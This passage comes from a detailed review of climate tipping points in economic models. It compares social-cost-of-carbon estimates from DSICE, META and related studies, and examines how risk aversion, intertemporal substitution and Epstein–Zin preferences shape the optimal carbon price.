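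- raise climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 5 °C;
- halve the rate at which CO2 leaves the atmosphere;
- make ordinary damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square.

Each tipping point has its own unknown threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 7.8 °C. This upper limit was set so that a planner in 2005 would expect the first of the three crossings at 2.5 °C, the same as in the corresponding model with one threshold. Adding tipping points therefore does not lower the temperature at which the first crossing is expected in this model, whereas in DSICE it more than doubles the hazard.

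The tipping points affect one another only through the climate and the economy. If warming feedbacks strengthen, for example, the planet heats up further, which brings the other thresholds closer and makes a steeper damage function more costly.

The three tipping points together raise the optimal tax for 2015 from $5.7 to $11 per tCO2. In separate runs, the change in damage adds $2.4, the higher climate sensitivity $1.5 and the weaker carbon sinks $1.1. The combined increase is about 5% larger than the sum of these, and about 30% larger in 2050. Without interaction, the combined increase should be smaller than the sum, because an emission cut that helps avoid one threshold also helps avoid the others. Even so, Lemoine and Traeger conclude that adding up results from separate models gives a reasonable first estimate of the tax.

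The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also reports that tipping nearly doubles the tax, lowers peak warming by about 1 °C, and raises the cost of delaying the optimal policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

The starting tax of $5.7 is low because Lemoine and Traeger removed a smooth allowance for catastrophes from the DICE damage function. That allowance accounts for about half of the damage at 1 °C. In the 2015 DSICE paper, which kept the usual damage function, the tax without tipping would be about $12 per tCO2 in 2015. The comparison is rough because the two models represent the climate differently, but it suggests that much of the doubling replaces the allowance they removed.

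Cai and colleagues object that the tipping points in Lemoine and Traeger's model are loosely defined, take effect instantly and have arbitrary probabilities. They attribute the gap between that model's doubling of the SCC and their own eightfold increase to differences in both tipping points and preferences. Their sensitivity tests suggest that preferences matter far more than the tipping points. With standard DICE preferences, their five events multiply the SCC by 1.9, almost the same as in Lemoine and Traeger's model.

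### Eight tipping points without a planner

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers on the economics of tipping, kept the 21 that represent some of the underlying physics, and rebuilt the tipping points from these papers in a single model, META. They ran META with a fixed emissions scenario, rather than having a planner choose the best policy, and then ran it again with extra emissions in 2020 to calculate the SCC.

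In the main scenario, which has moderate emissions, tipping raises the average SCC by 24.5%, from $52 to $65 per tCO2. The table shows the effect of each tipping point on its own.

| Tipping point | Change in the average SCC |
|---|---|
| Methane hydrates (frozen methane in the seabed) | +13.1% |
| Permafrost carbon | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
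| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and snow | −1.7% |

The last figure is negative because standard climate models assume that melting ice and snow amplify warming at a constant rate, whereas in META this effect weakens as less ice and snow remain.

The tipping points' separate effects on the social cost of carbon (SCC) add up to 24.5%, the same as their combined effect, so interactions make no difference overall. Dietz and colleagues found that helpful and harmful interactions cancel out. For the six tipping points that raise the SCC, the combined effect is 28.9%, while the separate effects add up to 27.6%. The model leaves out 12 of the 56 possible interactions.

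The distribution of increases in the SCC has a long upper tail. In the main scenario, the median increase is 18.8%, but one simulation in 200 gives an increase of more than 132%. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emission scenario, the discounting and the way damage affects growth, the average increase rose to 42.8%, and tipping at least doubled the SCC in about a tenth of the simulations. The 95% range runs from a decrease of 0.3% to an increase of 186%. Methane hydrates contribute a lot to this uncertainty, since their effect ranges from 4% to 49% depending on how much methane escapes.

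META and DSICE both find that tipping raises the SCC, but for almost entirely different reasons. The Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and El Niño make up 93% of the expected cost in DSICE. In META, the Atlantic circulation lowers the SCC, the Amazon does harm only through the carbon it releases, and El Niño is included only through its effect on the Indian monsoon. Most of the increase in META comes from methane hydrates and permafrost, neither of which is a separate tipping point in DSICE. The modest total in META therefore mostly shows how small the cost is when a modeller counts only losses that someone has already estimated, and it can't be used to check the larger total in DSICE.

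### The dispute over the damages

In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022), Keen, Lenton and colleagues particularly criticized META's estimate that tipping points reduce world consumption by about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C. The Earth was last 6 °C warmer about 40 million years ago, and Keen and colleagues call it inconceivable that losing critical parts of today's climate would reduce consumption so little. Timothy Lenton had also worked on DSICE.

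They make three further criticisms. A quadratic curve is too smooth to represent tipping. META's estimate of damage to non-market goods, such as health and ecosystems, comes from an older model that assumed a 2% loss at 2.5 °C without good evidence. And META relies on a study in which a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation benefits the world economy, although other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production.

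Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the 1.4% is only the additional loss from tipping, and that total climate damage in the model is much larger. They added that most of their results exclude the non-market estimate, and that including it changes the increase in the SCC only from 24.5% to 26.9%. They agreed that their figures are probably too low, since the underlying research omits some tipping points and many of their effects. If warming permanently slowed growth instead of reducing output in each year, the SCC would be almost 100 times as high, though they think the latest evidence does not support this extreme case.

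The reply answers the criticism of non-market damage well, and Keen and colleagues' alternatives are much less plausible than the estimate they criticise. At the current warming of about 1.4 °C, their steeper quadratic curve implies that non-market losses have already reached 16%, and their S-shaped curve implies 19%.

The main objection, which does not depend on those curves, is that META includes no loss from changed rainfall or failed harvests after an Atlantic collapse, and none from the Amazon beyond its carbon. Omitting a loss because nobody has measured it is the same as assuming it is zero. The 24.5% is therefore more useful as a lower estimate than as a central one, although more than half of it depends on the highly uncertain methane release.

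### Newer evidence on the links

Recent research supports the idea that tipping points tend to make one another more likely. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* finds that most of the 20 interactions its scientists assessed are destabilising. The Atlantic circulation is involved in 45% of them, so the quality of any model with several tipping points depends heavily on how it represents that circulation.

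One link in DSICE now looks doubtful. Cai and colleagues assume that an Atlantic collapse raises the Amazon's hazard by 55%. Yet *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (2025) cites an earlier study of five linked tipping points that found the effect uncertain. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) notes that a collapse could bring more rain to the southern Amazon and so help stabilise it. If this stabilising effect dominated, an Atlantic collapse would protect part of the forest, and the SCC would fall even further after the collapse.

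DSICE also has no separate event for thawing permafrost, which can push other systems towards their thresholds by warming the whole planet. ICCI's *Permafrost Carbon-Climate Feedback Increases Earth System Tipping Risks* (2026) summarises a study of this effect when temperature stabilises and when it temporarily overshoots a target. Many climate models do not fully represent the feedback, so they may underestimate long-term warming. In META, by contrast, permafrost emissions raise the global temperature, which affects all the other tipping points.

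These newer studies concern physical risks, so they change the inputs to an SCC calculation but don't provide a new SCC. An economist could use them to revise the interaction table in DSICE, but would still need final damage levels for the Atlantic and the Amazon, which affect the result much more.

### Tipping points in official carbon values

For years, the official US social cost of carbon included tipping only as a rough average. In 2010, the government set it at $21 per tCO2 using three models, including DICE with its smooth allowance for catastrophes. The Biden administration adopted a value of $51 in 2021. The economist Gernot Wagner, a co-author of META, told Roberts in *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* that this value rested on "decade-old assumptions".

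In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency raised its preferred value for the social cost of carbon to about five times what it had been a decade earlier. The agency acknowledged that its models still left out abrupt losses from crossing climate thresholds, so the increase came from other changes, such as new damage estimates and lower discount rates. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the $51 value and withdrew the group's estimates.

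The US Department of Energy (DOE) argues in *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) that tipping points do not justify major revisions to the SCC. It calls META's increase of about 25% modest and says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers the main causes, permafrost and methane hydrates, very unlikely. This objection is reasonable for methane hydrates, without which META's increase would be only about 11%, but weak for permafrost, which is already thawing. DOE also ignores the upper tail of META's results and the warning that the average is probably too low.

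A more general argument in the same chapter is that some abrupt changes may be impossible to predict. If so, small changes in assumptions could produce any SCC, and governments would do better to prepare for disasters of every kind. The results so far are less arbitrary. When Cai and colleagues test different damages and durations, the lowest SCC they obtain is $50 per tCO2, well above the $36 they obtain without tipping.

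Britain and the European Union avoid the problem because they no longer estimate the damage from a tonne of CO2 when they appraise policies. They instead use the carbon price needed to meet their emission targets. Tipping points can affect this price only through the choice of target. A government that tightened its target because of new evidence about the Greenland ice sheet would raise its carbon value without having to estimate what losing the ice sheet would cost.

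## Risk aversion and the wish for smooth consumption

A planner who faces a tipping hazard has to compare consumption across possible futures and across years. Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly the planner dislikes differences in consumption between futures. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how readily the planner accepts differences between years, so a low ψ means a strong wish for smooth consumption. DICE uses a single curvature parameter, φ, for both attitudes, which forces γ to equal 1/ψ. Epstein–Zin preferences remove that restriction, but the modeller then has to choose and justify two values instead of one.

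### What a gamble costs

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure level of consumption that the planner considers exactly as good, such as the 99 that a planner with φ = 2 would accept in place of an even chance of 90 or 110. For any gamble over consumption c,

CE = (E[c^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

where E is the probability-weighted average. (At γ = 1, a logarithmic version replaces the formula.) If γ is zero, the certainty equivalent is simply average consumption. If γ is positive, it is lower, and the gap is the risk premium: what the planner would give up, on top of the expected loss, to be rid of the gamble. Risk aversion of this kind is "relative" because the premium is a fixed share of consumption, whether the planner is rich or poor.

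Suppose consumption is normally 1 and has a 10% chance of falling by 10%. The average is 0.99. With γ = 2,

E[c^(−1)] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1/0.9) = 1.0111, so CE = 1/1.0111 = 0.9890

and the premium is 0.001, or 0.1% of consumption. The table repeats the calculation for higher risk aversion and a larger loss.

| Gamble | Expected loss | Premium, γ = 2 | Premium, γ = 3.066 | Premium, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
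| 10% chance of losing 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% chance of losing 30% | 3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 9.7% |

Tripling the loss multiplies the premium by 11 when γ is 2 and by almost 16 when γ is 10. The planner values an extra dollar in proportion to c^(−γ), so after a 30% loss a dollar is worth twice its normal value at γ = 2 and 35 times at γ = 10. After a 10% loss, it is worth only 1.2 and 2.9 times its normal value. Loss size and risk aversion therefore reinforce each other, and neither has much effect if the other is small.

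The smaller gamble resembles the default tipping event in the 2015 version of DSICE. With γ = 2, as in that model, the premium is only about a tenth of the expected loss, which suggests that the insurance motive in the default run is weak. *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2013) likewise reports that uncertainty about the size of the damage hardly affects the carbon tax when γ is below 2.

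### Why DICE cannot isolate risk aversion

In a growing economy, raising φ in DICE increases both risk aversion and the discount rate (r = ρ + φg), so it would not isolate the effect of risk aversion. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2012), in *Epstein-Zin utility in DICE*, point out that combining strong risk aversion with concern for the future would require a negative ρ, which is hard to justify.

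The discounting effect is by far the larger of the two. Raising φ from 2 to 10 triples what the planner would pay to avoid the larger gamble in the table, from 4.1% to 12.7% of consumption. If ρ is 1.5% and consumption per person grows by 1.3% a year, its average over the first 150 years in the DICE run that Ackerman and colleagues use, the same change raises the discount rate from 4.1% to 14.5%. This cuts the weight on a loss a century away by a factor of more than 10,000. A planner with φ = 10 would therefore give almost no weight to the loss of an ice sheet in the distant future, despite being very averse to a gamble today. A higher φ would lower the discount rate only in a shrinking economy, where later people are poorer.

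Ackerman and colleagues cite work by Kaufman showing that a higher risk premium can lead to smaller emission cuts in models like DICE, and that this paradox disappears under Epstein–Zin preferences.

Ha-Duong and Treich (1999), in *Recursive Intergenerational Utility in Global Climate Risk Modeling*, call the restriction γ = 1/ψ suspicious because it links risk aversion to the wish for smooth consumption, which are conceptually different attitudes. They cite an experiment in which Barsky and colleagues asked people about hypothetical choices and found no correlation between the two. When Ha-Duong and Treich separated the attitudes in a small climate model, higher risk aversion raised the optimal carbon tax, while a stronger wish for smooth consumption generally worked like a higher discount rate. Their 2004 article *Risk aversion, intergenerational equity and climate change* reports that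 the optimal energy tax is several times more sensitive to preferences when the two attitudes are separate.

### The Epstein–Zin recursion

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed their preferences in 1989, building on earlier work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus. Their formula defines welfare in one year, U(t), from consumption in that year and welfare in the next:

U(t) = { (1 − β) · c(t)^(1−1/ψ) + β · [CE(U(t+1))]^(1−1/ψ) }^(1/(1−1/ψ))

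CE(U(t+1)) = ( E[U(t+1)^(1−γ)] )^(1/(1−γ))

The second line applies the same certainty equivalent to next year's welfare instead of consumption. Because U(t+1) includes welfare in every later year, the planner is comparing whole futures. Only this line contains γ.

The first line combines present consumption with that certainty equivalent. The discount factor β sets the weight on the future and equals 1/(1 + ρ), or about 0.985 when ρ is 1.5%. The exponent 1 − 1/ψ determines how far a good year can make up for a bad one. The outer exponent converts the result back into units of consumption, so consuming 100 every year forever gives a welfare of 100. DSICE also multiplies each year's utility by the number of people alive.

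If there is no risk, the certainty equivalent of next year's welfare is that welfare itself, and γ drops out. The Ramsey formula becomes

r = ρ + g/ψ

so the planner can become more averse to risk without discounting a certain future any more heavily.

The standard case returns when γψ = 1. The exponents 1 − γ and 1 − 1/ψ are then equal, and raising the certainty equivalent to that power leaves just the average, E[U(t+1)^(1−γ)]. If W(t) stands for U(t)^(1−γ), the recursion becomes

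W(t) = (1 − β) · c(t)^(1−γ) + β · E[W(t+1)]

Substituting the same expression for W(t+1), then for W(t+2) and so on, gives a discounted sum of expected c^(1−γ). Apart from a constant factor, this is the DICE objective with φ = γ.

Notation differs between papers. Cai and colleagues (2013) use ψ for the inverse of the elasticity. Ha-Duong and Treich also use the inverse, which they call resistance to intertemporal substitution.

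### Learning early or late

A side effect of separating γ from ψ is that the planner may care when uncertainty ends, even if the information is useless. Suppose consumption stays constant for 50 years and then has a 10% chance of falling by 30% forever. Nobody can change the odds, but the planner can learn the outcome either today or in year 50. With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and ρ = 1.5%, the planner would give up about 3% of consumption in every year to learn it today. The figure is 0.45% with γ = 3.066 and zero if γ equals 1/ψ.

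Learning the bad news in year 50 cuts the planner's remaining welfare by the full 30%, while learning it today cuts welfare by only 15% because 50 good years still lie ahead. Early news therefore replaces some of the risk across possible futures with unevenness across years, which suits a planner who minds risk more than unevenness. Ha-Duong and Treich explain that the planner prefers early resolution of uncertainty exactly when γ is greater than 1/ψ.

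This preference affects tipping because most of the damage comes years after the trigger. In the default DSICE event, output falls by only 0.2% in the first year. Welfare counts all later years, so it drops by roughly 6% at once if the discount rate is 2 percentage points above growth. In the Epstein–Zin formula, γ applies to that 6% drop.

The high values of γ that economists take from financial markets may also imply that people would pay implausibly large amounts to resolve uncertainty early. Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, cite a 2014 paper by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, who argue that this creates a new puzzle. Giving up 3% of consumption forever seems too much for information that cannot change anything.

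### Values taken from share prices

The main evidence for separating the two parameters comes from the equity premium, the extra return that investors earn on shares. *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* (Kelleher and Wagner, 2018) reports that US shares have returned about 6.4% a year since 1871, and government bonds about 1.6%. Such a large gap suggests that investors strongly dislike risk. With a single parameter, φ, however, strong risk aversion also implies high interest rates on safe bonds. US consumption per person grew by an average of 1.9% a year between 1930 and 2008, with a standard deviation of about 2.2%. At φ = 10, the safe interest rate should then be above 16%, even after a correction for uncertain growth. Setting γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 avoids this contradiction.

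Cai and colleagues accept that climate risks are not directly related to share returns, but argue that the equity premium still shows how much society will pay to make consumption less risky.

The table compares the parameters in four models. The discount rates come from the Ramsey formula with ρ = 1.5% and growth of 2%, and the premiums are for a 10% chance of losing 30% of consumption.

| Model | γ | ψ | Risk premium | Discount rate |
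|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSICE with one tipping event, 2015 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| DICE, 2013 version | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| DSICE with five tipping events, 2016 | 3.066 | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| DSICE with random economic growth, 2015 | 10 | 1.5 | 9.7% | 2.8% |

Moving from DICE to either of the last two rows changes both the discount rate and the attitude to risk, so a higher carbon price after such a move is not by itself evidence that risk aversion matters.

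The two values of γ come from different views of which risks investors fear. The value of 10 follows Bansal and Yaron (2004), who explained share prices by small but persistent swings in economic growth. The value of 3.066 comes from Pindyck and Wang (2013), who studied the risk of catastrophes. Cai and colleagues chose 3.066 for the model with five tipping events, noting that Barro's work on rare disasters supports a range of 3 to 4. They treat 10 as an upper bound.

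The gamble table helps to explain why the disaster studies need less risk aversion. A large loss produces a large premium even when γ is moderate, whereas small fluctuations produce one only when γ is high. An estimate of γ therefore depends on the risks that the economist assumes investors face. An economist who takes γ = 10 from a model without disasters and then adds a disaster may overstate the premium, so a value of 3 to 4 seems more consistent for a model whose only risk is tipping. The higher value is easier to justify in the version of DSICE that uses γ = 10, because that version includes the same kind of growth swings that Bansal and Yaron assumed.

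Rare disasters can explain the equity premium without Epstein–Zin preferences, as Hogan and Wagner point out, so share prices do not prove that these preferences are right.

### Whether ψ exceeds 1

The evidence on ψ is more divided, and the dispute matters more because the carbon price responds far more to ψ than to γ, according to Hogan and Wagner as well as Ackerman and colleagues. Hall (1988) measured how much households' saving responds to interest rates and found values of ψ close to zero. Ogaki and Reinhart argued that Hall had misspecified the model, but their estimates imply a ψ of only about 0.3 to 0.45. Ha-Duong and Treich report that even Epstein and Zin's early estimates put ψ between 0.2 and 0.8, with γ close to 1.

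Higher values of ψ come mostly from studies of investors. Vissing-Jørgensen and Attanasio (2003) found ψ above 1 in data on shareholders, and Barro used 2. Bansal and Yaron argued for a range of 0.5 to 1.5, and 1.5 became the usual choice in climate models. Hogan and Wagner quote a 2017 review by Thimme, who found it "hard to say" what the true value is but considered 1.5 reasonable.

They also identify a weakness in the source for the 2016 version of DSICE. Pindyck and Wang stress that their data cannot separate ψ from the rate of time preference, ρ, and they combine ψ = 1.5 with a ρ of 4.98%. At 2% growth, the Ramsey formula then gives a discount rate of 6.3%. With the same ψ but DICE's ρ of 1.5%, the rate is 2.8%, lower than in either Pindyck and Wang's model or DICE.

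One can still defend the low discount rate by comparing it directly with interest rates. Ackerman and colleagues assumed a safe return of 2%, set ψ at 1.5 and growth at 1.3%, and solved the Ramsey formula for ρ, which came to 1.13%. With the DICE value of ρ, the rate would be about 2.4%, much closer to historical bond returns than the 4.1% that φ = 2 implies. But a lower ρ with a lower ψ would match the same interest rate, so the comparison supports the discount rate, not ψ = 1.5 in particular.

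### Investors' choices and duties to future people

Even a precise estimate of how investors behave might be the wrong guide for climate policy, because someone who saves for retirement moves consumption between the years of one life, while a planner who lets the Greenland ice sheet melt imposes losses on other people, most of them not yet born. Leaving time preference aside, raising ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the value of a dollar to someone twice as rich from 25 cents to 63 cents. How much weight the richer person's dollar deserves is a moral question that can't be answered with data on share ownership.

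Kelleher and Wagner's general objection is that nobody can derive what society ought to do from observing what people do. They add that Epstein–Zin preferences treat society as a single long-lived person. The formula uses γ for both a person's dislike of risk in their own life and society's dislike of risk to everyone, and it uses ψ for both smooth consumption within a life and equality between generations. It therefore obscures that any climate policy makes some people better off and others worse off. DSICE's population weights account for the number of people, but the model still has one planner with one γ and one ψ.

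Economists who prefer market data reply that policy in a democracy should reflect what citizens want, so analysts should not replace citizens' preferences with their own ethical views. Nordhaus made a similar complaint about Stern's choice of a low discount rate. Kelleher and Wagner answer, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, that citizens in a democracy try to persuade one another as well as vote, so an economist who argues for a particular ψ on moral grounds is contributing to that debate without overriding anyone's vote.

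On this view, market evidence is still relevant to γ, because share prices give some evidence of how much living people would pay to reduce risks to their own consumption. They give much less evidence about what the living owe to later generations, which is the main question in choosing ψ for a climate model.

There is also a moral case for separating the two parameters, which does not depend on how investors behave. Broome argues that the standard formula adds up the years of a life independently, so it cannot count a life as better because it improves steadily instead of swinging between good and bad years. Someone who thinks this pattern matters has a reason to reject the fixed link between γ and ψ.

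Kelleher and Wagner propose treating the output of such models as one input to a policy decision, alongside moral considerations that the formula leaves out. A modeller following this proposal would present carbon prices for values of ψ above and below 1 and state the discount rate that each value implies. Evidence from financial markets supports a value of γ between about 3 and 10, but no comparable evidence can justify a single value of ψ.

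## How much risk aversion changes the optimal policy

In models where tipping is the only risk, raising risk aversion (γ) from 3 to 10 changes the carbon price little unless tipping causes a large loss. Varying the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ), however, can change the price severalfold.

### Five tipping points under different preferences

In the 2016 version of DSICE, which has five tipping points, Cai and colleagues changed the planner's preferences in steps. The table gives the SCC for 2010 in dollars per tonne of CO2.

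| Preferences | ψ | γ | SCC without tipping | SCC with tipping | Added by tipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 0.69 | 1.45 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Higher ψ, with γ = 1/ψ | 1.5 | 0.67 | 36 | 104 | 68 |
| Default Epstein–Zin | 1.5 | 3.066 | 36 | 116 | 80 |
| Upper bound for γ | 1.5 | 10 | 36 | 146 | 110 |

Without tipping, this model contains no risk, so the SCC at ψ = 1.5 is $36 whatever the value of γ.

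Tipping is five times as costly in the second row as in the first, even though the planner in the second row is less risk-averse than the DICE planner. Raising γ from there to its default value adds only $12. Keeping γ at its default and setting ψ to 2 gives an SCC of $151, slightly more than raising γ to 10 does.

ψ has a large effect because it changes the discount rate. Suppose consumption grows by 1.3% a year and ρ is 1.5%. The planner then discounts a loss that is a fixed share of output at 2.1% a year, net of growth, with the DICE value of ψ and at 1.1% with ψ = 1.5. By the simple cost formula, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation costs 4.5 years of output in the first case and 10.9 in the second, valued at the time of the trigger. The trigger is probably decades away, so the lower rate raises the present value of the loss further.

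In Cai and colleagues' results, a planner whose risk aversion (γ) is only 0.67 would still choose a carbon price of $104, 90% of the default. This does not support their conclusion that the decision to try to avert tipping depends crucially on fairly high risk aversion.

### The 2,430 cases

Cai and colleagues (2015) test a wider range of preferences in a model with a single tipping event. They solve the model for 2,430 combinations of six variables: the hazard factor, the mean final loss, the uncertainty about that loss (q), the average duration, ψ and γ. The table gives the SCC for 2005, in dollars per tonne of carbon, for three events of increasing severity. Without tipping, the SCC is $37 at ψ = 0.5 and $94 at ψ = 1.5.

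| Tipping event | ψ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% loss over 200 years, hazard factor 0.0025, q = 0 | 1.5 | 110 | 111 | 112 |
| 5% loss over 50 years, hazard factor 0.0035, q = 0.2 | 0.5 | 48 | 52 | 55 |
| The same | 1.5 | 171 | 189 | 216 |
| 10% loss over 5 years, hazard factor 0.0045, q = 0.4 | 0.5 | 85 | 140 | 252 |
| The same | 1.5 | 370 | 586 | 817 |

For the 5% loss at ψ = 1.5, a fortyfold increase in γ raises the SCC by about a quarter. Most of what tipping adds to the SCC remains even when the planner has little aversion to risk, with $77 per tC at γ = 0.5 compared with $95 at γ = 10. For the most severe event, the same increase in γ more than doubles the SCC, from $370 to $817 per tC ($101 to $223 per tCO2). Even for this event, tripling ψ has a larger effect than multiplying γ by 40.

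The largest figures call for some caution because Cai and colleagues' December 2017 revision lowers the SCC for severe events when γ is high, though it barely changes the SCC for mild events. For the most severe event at γ = 10, the SCC is $462 per tC, down from $586 in the earlier version. The $817 figure is probably too high, but the revision has no equivalent figure because it tests γ only up to 15.

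At ψ = 0.5, the 2015 figures look more reliable. The SCC without tipping is $37 per tC, and the mildest event should add almost nothing to it. The 2015 version gives $39 with that event, whereas the revision gives $59.

In every version, a higher ψ or a higher γ raises the SCC when tipping is the only risk. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews this work, including the 2019 journal article.

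### Separating expected damage from pure risk

Adding a tipping point to a model makes the future worse on average and less certain. Comparing the social cost of carbon with and without tipping combines the two effects. Taconet, Guivarch and Pottier (2021), in *Social Cost of Carbon Under Stochastic Tipping Points*, separate them by treating tipping as an increase in expected damage plus a pure risk with an average of zero.

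Their derivation uses an economy that lasts for one period. Emissions E raise the probability p of tipping, which causes a loss J. Expected damage from tipping is pJ. If the world tips, the loss exceeds this average by (1 − p)J, and if it does not, the loss falls short of it by pJ. These deviations average out to zero, and their variance is

V = p(1 − p)J²

For a small risk, expected utility is approximately

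E[u] ≈ u(C) + ½ · u″(C) · V

where C is expected consumption and u″ is the curvature of utility, which is negative for a risk-averse planner. Dividing the harm from one more tonne by the value of one more dollar gives

SCC ≈ rise in expected damage + (γ / 2C) × rise in V

Both terms refer to the effect of one more tonne. (The paper's printed definition of relative risk aversion divides by consumption where the standard one multiplies by it. The formula here uses the standard definition.)

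The expected part is proportional to J, but the risk part is proportional to J². Halving the loss therefore halves the first and cuts the second by three quarters. If ordinary damage is small and consumption is close to 1, the ratio between the parts that tipping adds is

risk part / expected part ≈ ½ · γ · J · (1 − 2p)

The last factor is close to 1 when tipping is unlikely and reaches zero when the probability of tipping is one half. The table shows the ratio for a small p.

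| Loss | γ = 2 | γ = 3.066 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 100% |

The approximation becomes less accurate as the loss grows, and it tends to understate the risk part when γ is also high.

### What the numerical model adds

Taconet and colleagues then tested the result in a model similar to DICE, with many periods and larger losses. Warming is proportional to total past emissions. The tipping threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 7 °C. The planner learns from each new temperature, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model. Crossing the threshold lowers productivity immediately and permanently, by up to 50%.

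For each case, the effect of pure risk is the difference between the SCC with tipping risk and the SCC in a world without risk, where damage at each temperature equals its expected value. At 3 °C, for example, the prior probability of having crossed the threshold is 35%, so a 10% loss from tipping becomes a guaranteed extra loss of about 3.5%.

With ordinary DICE-style preferences (φ = 2) and a 10% loss, tipping triples the SCC from $34 to $103 per tCO2. Expected damage alone raises it to $97. Pure risk adds the remaining $6, which is 6% of the $103 and about 9% of the $69 that tipping adds, close to the approximation above.

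The next table shows how this share grows when γ is separate from ψ, which is 1.25 in these runs.

| Loss | γ | Share of the SCC due to pure risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | about 10% |
| 10% | 15 | about 40% |
| 25% | 5 | about 50% |
| 40% | 5 | about 80% |

Changing ψ alters the SCC but hardly affects these shares, because ψ governs the trade-off between present and future both with and without risk. The shares are also similar with a lower rate of time preference or a threshold that could be as high as 10 °C.

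Taconet and colleagues conclude that pure risk contributes less than 10% of the SCC when the loss is below 10% and γ is below 10. This rule is slightly too broad for losses near 10%, since their detailed results show that the share for a 10% loss already reaches 10% at a γ of about 4. The rule is more reliable for a 5% loss.

They also describe 10% as the high end of the losses in the literature and say that Lontzek and colleagues did not go beyond it. But Lontzek and colleagues tested losses of 20% and 30%, and the five tipping points in the 2016 version of DSICE together cause a 38% loss. In that model, raising risk aversion (γ) from 0.67 to 10 accounts for $42 of the $146 social cost of carbon, or 29%.

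The comparison with expected damage could also understate the effect of risk because the planner in this model knows how large the loss will be, while a real planner does not.

### Why the SCC rises in a straight line with damage variance

DSICE represents uncertainty about the size of the loss through q, and the SCC rises linearly with q. Cai and colleagues explain this with standard asset-pricing theory, in which the price of a risk depends on how closely it moves with total consumption. Once tipping has started, only the size of the loss makes output uncertain, apart from the timing of the stages. The loss and output therefore move together almost perfectly, so the price of the risk is proportional to the variance of the loss.

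The certainty equivalent gives the same result. If the final loss has mean J̄ and variance qJ̄², a planner would accept a certain loss of roughly

J̄ + ½ · γ · qJ̄²

in its place. The second term is a straight line in q, and its slope is proportional to γ. With J̄ = 10% and q = 0.4, it is 0.4% of output at γ = 2 and 2% at γ = 10. Uncertainty about the size of the loss should therefore make tipping about 4% more costly for the first planner and 20% more costly for the second.

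The full model gives similar numbers. In the 2017 revision, with a five-year process, a hazard factor of 0.0025 and ψ = 1.5, raising q from 0 to 0.4 increases tipping's contribution to the SCC by 6% at γ = 2 and by 25% at γ = 10.

Cai and colleagues say that in models with a single curvature parameter, the SCC depends only on the mean of the damage, not on its variance. The formula shows that this cannot be exactly right, because the planner in such models is still risk-averse. With φ = 2, the variance has a small effect.

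They suggest using the slope to value research. If scientists halved the uncertainty about the damage from tipping, the resulting fall in the SCC would measure how much that knowledge matters for policy. By this measure, research that reduces uncertainty about a 10% loss is worth far more than research that does the same for a 2.5% loss.

### The insurance argument

These results can be used to test the claim by Lontzek and colleagues that emission cuts work like insurance. In their default run, γ is 2, the loss is 10%, and tipping adds $18.9 per tC to the carbon price. If pure risk accounts for 9% of this increase, as in the model by Taconet and colleagues, the insurance premium is about $1.6 per tC, or 45 cents per tCO2, and the rest is expected damage. The true premium may be even smaller, because damage in DSICE builds up over 50 years and reduces welfare by less than 10% at the trigger.

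A premium this small cannot explain why the added price grows so slowly. The premium shrinks relative to expected damage as the probability of tipping rises towards one half. But even if it started at 10% of expected damage and fell to zero by 2100, it would slow the growth of the added price by only 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with the gap of 0.87 points that Lontzek and colleagues set out to explain.

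The 2017 paper offers new evidence for the insurance view. Cai and colleagues calculated the constant discount rate at which the present value of expected future damage from one more tonne equals the SCC. With no climate policy, this rate is 3.7% without tipping and 2.4% with it, at γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5. They take the lower rate as a sign of demand for insurance.

But the comparison between 3.7% and 2.4% overstates that demand. In the run without tipping, the return on capital is 2.7%, one percentage point below the discount rate for damage. That run has no risk, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the different timing of climate damage and the returns on capital. In the run with tipping, the discount rate for damage is only about 0.2 percentage points below the return on capital.

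Cai and colleagues add that tipping damage has little connection with short-run swings in consumption, so the planner should discount it less. This argument is reasonable for an economy with booms and recessions, but growth is certain in the runs that produced these rates.

The insurance motive is therefore modest for losses up to 10% and γ between 2 and 4. It becomes a major part of the case for emission cuts when the loss is much larger, or when γ is near 10 and the loss is close to 10%.

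### When economic growth is also uncertain

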